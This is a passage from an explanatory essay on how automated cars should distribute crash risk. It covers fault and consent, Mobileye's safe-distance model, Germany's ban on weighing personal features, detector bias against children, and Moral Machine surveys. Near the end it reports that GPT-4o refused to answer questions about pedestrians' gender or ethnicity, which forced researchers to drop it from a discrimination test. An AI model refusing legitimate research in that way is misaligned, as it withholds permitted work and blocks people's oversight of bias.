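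Because Jerry's responsibility is slight, Kauppinen suggests a lottery, with perhaps a 4/5 chance of endangering Jerry and a 1/5 chance of endangering Janey. Software could easily run such a lottery, though a human driver could not. Kauppinen doesn't derive the fractions, and they leave little room for differences in fault. Treating the two as equally innocent would mean a 50% chance for each. If a careful passenger already faces 80%, a reckless one can face only 20 points more.

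Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, reject the idea that Jerry is responsible, because he did only what other users of such cars do and was "simply unlucky". Kauppinen replies that bad luck frees Jerry from blame but not from liability. This is consistent with Kauppinen's definition, but it is still odd to single out one user for a risk that all of them impose. Users could share the financial cost of crashes through insurance, but they can't share physical injuries, so the car still has to favour someone when bodily harm is at stake.

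Jerry consents to a rule that favours Janey only if he knows about it and can refuse, so choosing to ride isn't enough. A robotaxi company could tell passengers that its cars protect people outside first, and those who then chose the car over a train would have little ground for complaint. Without that information, they have accepted only the ordinary dangers of a car journey. Kauppinen's argument doesn't need their consent, because it rests on the danger they knowingly create for others. But consent would support the same rule with less controversy. It couldn't support a rule that favours passengers, because a passenger can accept extra risk for herself but not for Janey.

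Some passengers have neither consented nor made a free choice. A child in the back seat goes where her parents take her. A blind man in a town without buses may be unable to reach work without a car. Kauppinen's condition about alternatives covers such people. He says that a driver taking a heart attack victim to hospital is fully excused if the victim has no other way to get there in time. To apply the condition, a car would need information about why each passenger was travelling and what alternatives they had.

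Makers seem to meet the conditions more clearly than passengers, because they choose to deploy a large fleet knowing that it will sometimes crash. They could answer that holding back a fleet safer than human drivers would lead to more deaths, so the alternative was unreasonable. Even if that answer fails, Kauppinen's principle applies only when the risk can be shifted to the responsible party, and a car cannot direct a crash at a company. The physical danger therefore falls on the passenger, who did less to create it, and the maker can be held responsible only afterwards, through blame and compensation.

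Kauppinen also says that the programmer is, and should be, a neutral third party. Berkey gives a reason to doubt that the programmer is neutral. Firms usually base their decisions on consumer preferences to maximise profit, so he is sceptical that they would comply with an ethical limit that reduced profit.

### People who step into the road

Suppose three people cross against a red light in front of an automated car. The first is an adult in a hurry, who meets all of Kauppinen's conditions. The second is a five-year-old chasing a ball, who cannot be expected to understand the danger. The third is running from an attacker and has no reasonable alternative. Only the first is liable, but a system that checks only for traffic violations would give all three less protection.

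A car might recognise the child by her size, but the attacker may be out of view. Kauppinen accepts this objection. He considers it practically impossible for present and near-future vehicles to judge recklessness, and concludes that they would sometimes injure people whose rights are intact. He suggests either accepting some of these injuries in exchange for fewer crashes, or having humans drive where collisions with people are likely.

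The second suggestion would rule out city robotaxis, and it relies on human drivers to judge motives in an emergency. In his example, the truck driver works out what the students are doing from their appearance and the time of year, although she has no time to brake. Few real drivers could do that. A vision-language model could be used to make similar guesses, but a car that gave less protection to people who looked drunk would also give less to some who were ill or frightened.

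The burden may also be out of proportion to the fault. The penalty for crossing on red is usually a small fine at most, which is far less serious than losing a leg. Kauppinen can reply that the car isn't punishing anyone, because somebody has to be harmed. This reply is convincing when the possible injuries are equal, but much less so if the car could save the three students by breaking the wrist of the man on the footpath.

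Kauppinen's view of degrees of responsibility seems to favour breaking the wrist. He imagines a pedestrian who can save herself from a careful driver's runaway car either by blowing it up or by diverting it into a tree, in which case the driver would lose a leg. He thinks she should divert it even if she loses a finger. An innocent person should therefore accept some harm to spare a slightly responsible person much greater harm. He doesn't say how much harm the innocent person should accept, or how quickly that amount falls as the other person's responsibility grows, and a planner would need both figures.

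In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) describes a test that depends less on motives. To decide when a person who injures another should pay, he compares the risks that the two impose on each other and allows for excuses. Two cars in traffic endanger each other about equally, but a car endangers a cyclist more than the cyclist endangers the car, since a collision changes the cyclist's speed far more than the car's. If this test applied to steering as well as to compensation, it would favour protecting the cyclist, even if she had run a red light, because the difference in weight would remain.

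### Ranking claims on the car

Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a different way to decide whom to protect, called Ethical Valence Theory. Under this theory, every road user has a claim on the car simply by being present, and the claim is stronger the worse their injury would be. Each person also has a "valence", a rank that represents how acceptable the public would find it to satisfy that claim. The car applies the theory in place of normal planning only when every available action would endanger someone's life or break a traffic rule.

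The car then combines claims and ranks according to a "moral profile". Under "risk-averse altruism", the car protects the person with the highest rank unless this would put its own passengers at severe risk. Under "threshold egoism", it protects its passengers unless this would put someone of higher rank at severe risk. Evans and colleagues define "severe" by the change in speed during the impact. The threshold is 6.9 metres per second for a pedestrian and 7.8 for people in a car that crashes head-on.

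In their worked example, a car can hit a young pedestrian, an oncoming car or a wall. The pedestrian ranks first, the people in the other car second and the automated car's own passengers third. The two profiles never choose the other car, and they swap victims when the speed changes:

| Moral profile | At 15 m/s (34 mph) | At 7.5 m/s (17 mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
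| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed of 34 mph, the names "altruistic" and "egoistic" don't describe the cars' behavior well. The altruistic car stops protecting the pedestrian because hitting the wall would severely injure its passengers, and the egoistic car stops protecting its passengers because hitting the pedestrian would also cause severe harm.

The thresholds also make the choice abrupt. An altruistic car hits the wall if that impact would be at 7.7 metres per second, but hits the pedestrian if it would be at 7.9, although an impact at that speed is also severe for a pedestrian. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that switching entirely from one party to the other may look extreme, and that many compromises are possible. A planner that weighed the two harms continuously would avoid this sudden switch.

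How the pedestrian came to be in the road makes no difference in the example. A designer could add fault to the ranking, but Evans and colleagues use a case from Goodall to show why this is difficult. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Hitting the helmeted rider does less harm but gives riders a reason not to wear helmets. Hitting the other rider looks like punishment for not wearing one. A rule about fault would similarly influence how people behave long before any crash.

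Evans and colleagues think passengers may see the car as acting on their behalf and so expect some partiality from it, whereas Kauppinen takes the decision to ride as a reason to give passengers more of the risk. The expectation of partiality is weak support for endangering pedestrians, who never agreed to it. But Evans and colleagues present their theory as a framework for different moral positions and do not claim that either profile is correct. The follow-up, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), combines the theory with a strategy that describes the risk of possible crashes using only parameters set in advance.

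### A formula for following distance

Engineers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated driving systems, use fault to limit what their own car may do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that no car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, since a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. It can aim never to cause one. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns the legal duty of care into five rules:

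1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into the vehicle ahead.
2. Leave other vehicles enough room when moving sideways.
3. Give way to prevent a crash, even when you have priority.
4. Take extra care where something blocks the view.
5. Prevent any crash that you can prevent without causing a different one.

For the first rule, the minimum safe distance d between two cars travelling in the same direction is:

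d = v(r) · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v(r) + a · ρ)² / (2 · b(min)) − v(f)² / (2 · b(max))

- v(r) is the speed of the rear car, and v(f) the speed of the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b(min) is the least braking that the rear car commits to afterwards.
- b(max) is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car.

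The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the response time is half a second, and a, b(min) and b(max) are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car must then stay 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40, metres behind, which is the same two-second gap as the rule of thumb for human drivers. If the distance falls below 40 metres, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 metres per second squared or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped.

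A car that always does this cannot hit the car in front, provided that car brakes no harder than expected and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof of this for movement along the lane. The rules don't depend on how a car makes its decisions, so engineers can apply them to a learned policy. The policy can set any gap above 40 metres, and the check overrides it below that.

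The distance depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| As above | 40 m |
| Rear car commits to braking at 6 instead of 4 | 22 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 instead of 8 | 45 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65 m |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set these values, because a car that prepared for every possibility would obstruct traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) interprets the model as forbidding aggressive driving but permitting assertive driving, and notes that the line between the two depends on what a society accepts. The choice of b(max) helps set that line. A low value shortens everyone's journey and leaves less protection when somebody brakes unusually hard.

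The braking limit, b(max), also determines who is at fault. Suppose the front driver sees a child and brakes at 10 when b(max) is 8. A car 40 metres behind that does only the minimum the model requires would hit the driver's car at about 14 mph. Under the model, the front driver is responsible for the crash because she braked harder than others may expect. The paper applies the same limit to automated cars, which should never brake harder than b(max). If an automated car could brake harder, the rule protects the people behind it at the child's expense.

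### When somebody else errs

Under the model, a car must sometimes brake even when it has priority. If a pedestrian is waiting at a red light, the car may approach at normal speed and assume that she will stay on the pavement. If she steps out while the car is at a safe distance, it must brake. If she steps out later and the car hits her, the car is not responsible. Her reasons for stepping out make no difference. This avoids Kauppinen's problem of reading minds, but it means that the model treats the person fleeing an attacker the same as the adult in a hurry.

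The fifth rule adds a duty to evade. Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path. The car must swerve into the next lane, even across lane markings, if it can do so without causing another collision. It would not be allowed to swerve towards the road worker to save the three pedestrians.

However, the paper defines an evasive manoeuvre as one that avoids the collision altogether. If the pedestrian steps out too late for that, the formal rules let a car with priority drive on normally, without braking to soften the impact. Uber's software had a similar gap when one of the company's cars hit Elaine Herzberg. Developers can and should add a rule for reducing injury, because a car can be blameless under this model and still do far more harm than necessary.

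People hidden from view are harder to deal with. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues let a car assume that a pedestrian behind a parked car will not jump out, because otherwise it could hardly move. Mobileye now describes a crowded school drop-off zone as a place for extra caution. Both can fit the model, because the speed it assumes for hidden road users can vary by location. But we can't tell from the model alone whether the Waymo car in Santa Monica was going too fast at 17 mph. Someone first has to decide whether cars near a school should be expected to allow for a running child.

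It may be that nobody is responsible for a crash. Suppose one car is following another at a safe distance on a motorway. The leading car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the follower, with traffic beside it, crashes into that vehicle. The follower was entitled to assume that the leader was keeping a safe distance too. The leader broke the rules but hit nobody, and the paper leaves it unclear whether the leader can be blamed. The claim that there would be no crashes holds only if every road user follows the rules.

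### Standards for the assumptions

According to Mobileye, an industry alliance in China approved a standard in 2019 that bases safe distances and proper responses on the model. Standard 2846, published in 2022 by the standards body IEEE, is broader. It lists the minimum assumptions about other people's reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in certain scenarios, whichever safety model they use. It does not cover errors of perception and prediction, so a car could satisfy the assumptions and still mistake a person for an object that will not move. IEEE says the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

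A companion document, IEEE 3321, followed in April 2025 with guidance on applying the assumptions, including how to find suitable values. In May 2026, IEEE reported an amendment to the standard that covers more scenarios and road users. The working group's eight active voting members are all companies: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Regulators occasionally attend as observers, though Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted them involved in choosing the values.

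## Equal treatment of persons

Fault and consent depend on what people do, but nobody chooses their age or skin tone, so a car that protected people differently on those grounds would need some other justification. Unequal protection could be deliberate, if designers gave some people's safety more weight because of their age, sex or status. It could also be unintended, for example if a car failed to detect some people. Germany has legislated on deliberate unequal protection, and most of the experimental evidence concerns the unintended kind.

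### What the German rules forbid

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a 14-member ethics commission, chaired by a former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and senior figures from Daimler and Volkswagen. Their report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), contains 20 rules, three of which deal with unavoidable harm:

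- Rule 7 gives human life top priority. A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Rule 8 concerns genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between two lives. These depend on the specific situation, so nobody can program them in a way that is "ethically unquestionable".
- Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features, and names age, gender and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

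Rule 8 draws on how German law treats human drivers. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides culpability afterwards, knowing the circumstances, while a programmer has to decide what the vehicle will do before they arise.

Part of this took effect as law on 28 July 2021. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce damage. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must take their importance into account, with human life first. If it cannot avoid endangering one human life or another, it may not further weight those lives by personal characteristics. The bill's explanatory notes link these requirements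 to the commission's findings.

The clause doesn't list features or set a rule about numbers, and it applies only when danger to somebody's life is unavoidable. A car may therefore slow down more for a child at the kerb than for an adult, because children are more likely to run out. This uses age to predict movement and doesn't rank anyone's life.

On 26 March 2026 the Bundestag passed a further amendment to the Road Traffic Act, the *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026). The aims in the federal government's draft include digital vehicle papers, parking enforcement and support for autonomous driving. Another bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), would amend the act to cut bureaucracy. None of these aims is a reason to revisit the ban on weighing personal features, but either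 measure could reword the section that contains it, so manufacturers need to check the current text.

### Equal worth and years of life

The argument from equal worth starts from the idea that people have a claim to protection simply because they are persons. Everyone is a person to the same degree, so neither youth nor wealth can strengthen the claim. A car that chose its victim by age would treat one person as worth less than another. In *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich, the business ethicist and commission member Christoph Lütge considers a car that must hit either a child or an older person. He says the car should not choose by personal characteristics, because human dignity is inviolable.

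The opposing argument is that a child has more life to lose. Suppose an eight-year-old can expect to live another 73 years and a 78-year-old another 10. Someone can believe the two have equal worth and still think the child would lose more by dying.

A planner would need a much more precise rule than "favour the child". The obvious one, minimising expected years of life lost, goes too far. A car following it would accept a 60% chance of killing the older person (6 expected years lost) to avoid a 10% chance of killing the child (7.3 years). Many people who would favour the child at equal odds would reject that. Age could instead be used only to break ties, but a planner's risk estimates will almost never be exactly equal.

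Remaining years also vary with sex, income and health, so a rule that counted them consistently would protect women over men of the same age, and rich people over poor ones. Defenders of priority by age can avoid this by appealing to "fair innings", the idea that everyone should have the chance of a full life and that an older person has already had most of theirs. Everyone who lives long enough is both young and old, so a rule based on age could treat people equally over their whole lives, which a rule based on sex could not. This is a good reason to regard age as the hardest case on the commission's list. However, people already old when such a rule begins would be given lower priority without having had its protection as children.

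Taking age into account can also help older people. The same impact is more likely to kill a frail 78-year-old than a healthy 30-year-old, so a harm model without age underestimates the older person's risk. Geisslinger and colleagues left age out of their harm model. Rule 9 also covers physical constitution, so it excludes a distinction that would help older people as well as one that would hurt them.

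Surveys that find a preference for sparing the young don't show whether that preference is fair. A practical advantage of banning decisions based on age is that the car doesn't have to guess anyone's age in the last second before a crash.

### Whether numbers may count

A ban on weighing personal features leaves open whether a car may save the larger group, because being one of three people in the road isn't a personal feature. Counting every person once seems the simplest way to treat them as equals, which favours saving the larger group. The Ethics Commission accepted part of this reasoning. It compared programming a car to minimise casualties with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance but lowers the risk for everyone. It concluded that such programming could be compatible with human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user "in equal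 measure".

That condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose that without the rule everyone has a 10 in a million chance of being killed, and that with it the chance falls to 4 in a million for people who usually walk in groups and 8 in a million for people who usually walk alone. Everyone benefits, as with vaccination, but some benefit more than others. A person who works alone beside traffic could even face a higher risk than without the rule, because cars would sometimes turn towards him to spare a group.

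The commission refused to infer that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. It relied on a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court on the Aviation Security Act, a law that had allowed the military to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The commission summarises the judgment as saying that sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims reduces them to instruments. On this view, a car may not swerve into the road worker to save the three pedestrians. The commission thought the answer might differ if several people were already in imminent danger and the only question was how many to save, but its members could not agree.

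The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that numbers should not count, even in a choice between saving one person and saving five. He reasoned that nobody loses five lives when five people die, since each loses one, just as the single person would. He would toss a coin to give everyone an equal chance. The usual reply starts from a case with one person on each side, where a coin toss is fair. If a second person joins one side and the choice is still made by coin toss, her presence makes no difference to the decision, although she has as much at stake as the others. Giving her claim the same effect as theirs favours saving the larger group, and it does not require considering anyone's age.

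The reply is convincing when everyone is already in the car's path, but weaker for the road worker, who is safe unless the car turns towards him. A car can therefore take into account how many people are at risk without considering their personal features, as rule 9 suggests, but this doesn't show that harming fewer people can justify every swerve.

### Unequal yielding

Rules about dilemmas apply only when a crash is unavoidable, so they don't cover a car that stops less often for some pedestrians than for others. Human drivers already behave this way. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer than white ones for drivers to yield. Long waits also tempt people to cross when it isn't safe.

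The team tested whether general-purpose language models, which some researchers use to guide driving decisions, have similar biases. They turned real street images of pedestrians about to cross into 3,157 written scenes with no personal details. They then added a detail about the pedestrian, such as gender, religion or disability, and asked the model whether to stop. Any change in the answer had to come from the added words.

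The results differed greatly between models. Qwen-3, a small model with 8 billion parameters, stopped in 92% of scenes when the text gave no gender and in 61% when the pedestrian was a woman. It stopped in 10% of scenes when the pedestrian was "paralysed". Llama-3.1 stopped at least 99.6% of the time for every disability label except "paralysed", for which it stopped 95% of the time. Mistral stopped slightly more often for women than for men (98% against 97%). For GPT-4o, the one large model in the test, most differences were not statistically significant.

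These tests used chatbots with no driving-specific training, so they don't measure how any car on the road behaves. The low figure for "paralysed" might also reflect a model's error about whether such a person could be about to walk across. But the scenes were chosen because the pedestrian did cross, so that error would still be dangerous. The experiment shows that a decision can depend on a personal feature that no engineer chose to weigh.

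### How detection becomes unequal

A car can also treat people unequally before it makes any decision about them, for example because its sensors detect some people later than others. A person's height in a camera image is proportional to their real height divided by their distance, so a 1.1-metre child at 38 metres looks about as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 60 metres. If a detector needs a certain number of pixels to recognise a person, the car must be 22 metres closer to the child than to the adult. At 30 mph, that is about 1.7 seconds less warning.

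Training data can widen the gap. When a group appears less often in the data, the network has fewer examples of it to learn from. The group also has less influence on the result, because a network usually learns by reducing its total error over all examples. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) reports that 2,724 people were labelled as lighter-skinned and 789 as darker-skinned in the training images of BDD100K, a large American collection of street scenes.

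Evaluation can hide a detector's failures on some groups of people. Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, labelled 20,115 pedestrians by age, and only 591 were children. In their revised results, detectors missed 23.75% of adults on average. A detector that missed the same share of adults and every child would still have an overall miss rate of only 26%, because children make up just 3% of the sample. Researchers also tend to exclude people who are small in the image or partly hidden, which leaves out many of the hardest cases. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) instead analyses fairness by pose and occlusion (how much of a person is hidden).

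### Age and skin tone in the detection studies

Wilson and colleagues tested eight versions of two widely used detectors on 487 people in BDD100K. They scored each detector by average precision, which combines how many people it finds with how many of its detections are correct. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped enough with the true one. With a required overlap of 75%, the average score was 67.1% for lighter-skinned people and 55.9% for darker-skinned people. With a required overlap of 50%, the scores were 92.0% and 91.4%.

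The gap therefore came mostly from how tightly the boxes fitted, and hardly at all from whether the detectors found the person. A loose box can still matter if it makes a car misjudge its distance from someone. But only 100 of the people tested were darker-skinned, and the researchers calculated that their estimate for this group could be off by 17 percentage points, more than the gap itself.

Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street scenes, recorded in European and American cities. Their first version reported that detectors missed darker-skinned people more often by 7.52 percentage points. The revised version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, replaces this with a gap of 0.44 points in the opposite direction, which is not statistically significant. The finding in the original title should no longer be quoted. The gap for children survived the revision,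 at 20.14 points:

| Average miss rate | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Women | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Men | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Darker-skinned people | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |
| Lighter-skinned people | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |

All eight detectors missed a significantly larger share of children than of adults. The more accurate detectors also had this problem. Faster R-CNN, one of the best tested, missed 5.24% of adults but 26.06% of children. Women were harder to detect than men at night, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors.

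The average does not show how the detectors differed on skin tone. Three missed significantly more lighter-skinned people, by 2 to 4 points, and none missed significantly more darker-skinned people. The two research teams' results are not independent, since both used BDD100K and the skin tone labels that Wilson and colleagues had collected for it. Together, the results give good evidence that research detectors miss some age groups more often than others, but no reliable evidence that these detectors miss darker-skinned people more often.

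Li and colleagues think children's small size in the image may explain the gap by age. The gap remained when they retested with fewer adults in the sample, so the mix of people in the test doesn't explain it. The retest can't show whether training on more children would help, because the detectors had already been trained.

### From research detectors to cars on the road

These miss rates don't apply directly to a robotaxi. The researchers tested each detector on single camera images, whereas a car's cameras capture the same person many times a second and the car can combine the detections. If misses were independent, a detector that missed a child in 44% of images would miss the child in ten consecutive images about three times in 10,000. The true figure is higher by an unknown amount, because a child who is small and badly lit in one image will look much the same in the next.

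Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar. Lidar supplies its own light, so it should reduce the disadvantage at night and any effect of skin tone in a camera image. It may help children less, since a smaller body reflects fewer laser pulses. Cars that rely on cameras alone are closer to the researchers' set-up, although their makers train on much more data. The studies show what developers should test for, but only results from complete driving systems, broken down by group, could show how large the gap is on the road.

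A maker that has measured such a gap and releases the car anyway foresees the inequality, even if nobody intends it, and needs to justify accepting it. One justification could be that the car still protects children better than human drivers do, but the maker would need figures for children specifically to show this.

### Labelling people to protect them equally

To find out whether a car fails to detect children more often than adults, someone has to label which pedestrians are children. Engineers may also need to use those labels in training to correct any gap. Both steps seem to conflict with the rule that a car must not distinguish people by personal features.

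Wilson and colleagues tried such a correction by retraining a detector with errors on darker-skinned people given three times the usual weight. At the strict threshold, its score for this group rose from 53.5% to 58.3%, and its score for lighter-skinned people rose from 59.8% to 63.4%. The gap narrowed only slightly, but neither group lost protection. The skin-tone labels were used only in training, so the finished detector did not need them.

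This resolves most of the paradox. The German clause restricts what a car may weigh when lives are in danger, and developers can use a label in testing or training without ever giving it to the car. The label also serves a different purpose, which is to help the system detect a person whose life will then count the same as anyone else's. A car would violate the clause if it estimated a pedestrian's age during an emergency and gave that estimate a weight in its cost function.

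It is better to reduce misses for the group that the detector misses most often, without increasing them for others, than to aim for equal miss rates. A developer could equalise the rates by making the detector miss more adults, which is the same levelling-down problem that the equality rule has in planning. If misses for children can't be reduced without missing more adults, someone has to decide how many extra missed adults are acceptable for each additional child detected, which again means weighing people by age, this time during training.

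The labels are also imperfect. Wilson and colleagues found that even the same person labelled small images inconsistently, so they kept only large ones, which excludes distant pedestrians. Li and colleagues left out disability because they could not identify it reliably in such images. Yoldas and colleagues wanted to test how GPT-4o responds to photographs of pedestrians, but it refused to answer questions about the pedestrians' gender or ethnicity. This refusal, meant to prevent discrimination, forced them to exclude the model, so they could not check it for discrimination.

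Developers can reduce some gaps in detection without demographic labels. If children are hard to detect because they are small, better detection of all small figures should help them, along with short adults and anyone far away. But developers would still need to know which people in the test images were children to check whether detection of children had improved.

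## Public moral preferences

Engineers have no special authority to decide how many more adults a detector may miss for each additional child it detects, or how a planner should weigh a cyclist's risk against a passenger's. One suggestion is to ask the public. Surveys might predict which cars people will ride in and tolerate on their streets. They might also be evidence of how cars ought to behave, but treating them that way needs much more argument.

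### The car people want others to have

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015; published in *Science* in 2016) reports six online studies of nearly 2,000 US residents. In the first study, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of people saved. Participants in the third study who imagined riding with a family member still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint of the scale on average.

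Participants were reluctant to buy a car that would sacrifice them and a family member to minimise deaths. Their median likelihood of buying one was 19 on a scale from 1 to 100, compared with 50 for a car that always protected its passengers. In the fourth study, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but 33 as a choice for the participants' own cars.

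Bonnefon and colleagues describe a social dilemma in which fewer people would die if every car minimised deaths, but each person has a reason to ride in one that protects its passengers. Governments often solve such problems by making everyone comply, but average support for legal enforcement was below the midpoint of the scale. The median likelihood of buying an automated car also fell from 59 without such regulation to 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could therefore delay the adoption of safer cars and cause more deaths than it prevents.

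Suppose automated cars would prevent 500 deaths a year in a region, and a rule about sacrificing passengers would prevent five more. If the rule delayed the cars by a year, it would take a century to make up for the 500 deaths not prevented. But the survey is weak evidence that the rule would cause a delay. It measured buying intentions, and robotaxi passengers don't buy the car. Participants also answered just after imagining their own deaths, when nobody could buy such a car, and the paper cautions that these attitudes might not last.

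### Forty million decisions

The same three researchers then joined a much larger project, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories through a website launched in June 2016. Each screen showed an automated car that could not avoid killing one of two groups, and the user clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included babies, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats.

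Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and there were two for each of six comparisons: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number of characters. The software also varied which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

Because the software varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one separately. For age, they compared how often users spared young characters with how often they spared elderly ones, averaging over everything else. Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, list the differences:

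| Preference | Difference in the probability of being spared |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over elderly | 0.49 |
| Pedestrians crossing legally over those crossing illegally | 0.35 |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

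A difference of 0.49 means that users spared the young about three times in four, not that three-quarters of them wanted cars to favour the young. The result is compatible with half the users always saving the young and the other half ignoring age, which would give a difference of 0.50.

Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three groups. The Western group contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern group includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern group consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern group and stronger in the Southern one. Southern respondents also had stronger preferences for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

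The researchers grouped the countries by standardised scores, which show how countries compare with each other and can make small differences look large. Some of the national patterns are still informative. Users in countries with greater economic inequality favoured high-status characters more strongly, and those in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed illegally. Differences between individuals mattered less. Among the 492,921 users who completed a survey about themselves, none of the nine preferences reversed with age, education, sex, income, politics or religion.

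Two of the strongest preferences fit the German ethics commission's rules, which put people before animals and allow for reducing the number of injuries. The preference for the young conflicts with the commission's ban on considering age. Awad and his co-authors argue that a government with such a rule must be ready to explain it and to face a strong backlash when a car kills a child. They don't conclude that Germany should drop the ban.

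### Adding a third answer

The Moral Machine did not let users say that a person's age or sex should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this omission affected the results. They randomly divided 2,352 people in the United States and Britain into two groups and asked about one feature at a time. The first group had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The second could also answer that cars should treat both equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

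Awad and colleagues replied that the third answer was attractive because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. They argued that it could just as accurately have said that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tested a version that mentioned killing on 843 Americans, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. For gender, 92.6% still chose it, and for social status 84.7% did. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

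The reply also reported unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After making 13 decisions each, 585,531 users had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should matter, with the midpoint meaning that it should not matter. The midpoint was the most common answer for sex, fitness and social status, although users' earlier choices had clearly favoured high-status characters. For age, most answers still favoured the young. But each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own decisions, and Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair suspect that some users were reluctant to contradict those decisions by moving it to the middle.

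In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025), 102 participants could choose a third, impartial option when a car had to hit one of two people. They chose it 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant choosing at random and 61% when it meant alternating between the two kinds of victim. All three rules are impartial in the sense that they ignore who the people are, but only a random choice gives both people the same chance of being spared in a single crash. The results modestly support making the car stay on course by default.

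The answers about age changed greatly with the question:

| Third option offered | Save the young | Treat young and old alike |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | – |
| "Treat equally" | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| Choose who dies without considering personal features | 38.8% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 58.8% | 41.2% |

The first three rows come from Bigman and Gray's studies and the last from the 2025 experiment. The samples differ, so wording may not explain the whole change. But a government that wanted to follow the majority on age could find support for either policy.

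A car may also need to combine impartial rules. Suppose it will kill a mother and her child if it stays on course, but can swerve to hit only the mother or only the child. Staying on course is impartial but causes an unnecessary death. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman suggest choosing at random between the two swerves, which avoids that death and still ignores the victims' ages.

### The dispute over 81.6% and 17.9%

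In their book, Paulo and Kirchmair rely heavily on a public preference for saving the larger group. They report that in Bigman and Gray's second study, 81.6% preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer reads the study's supplementary data as showing the reverse, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment. If he is right, the book loses much of its empirical support.

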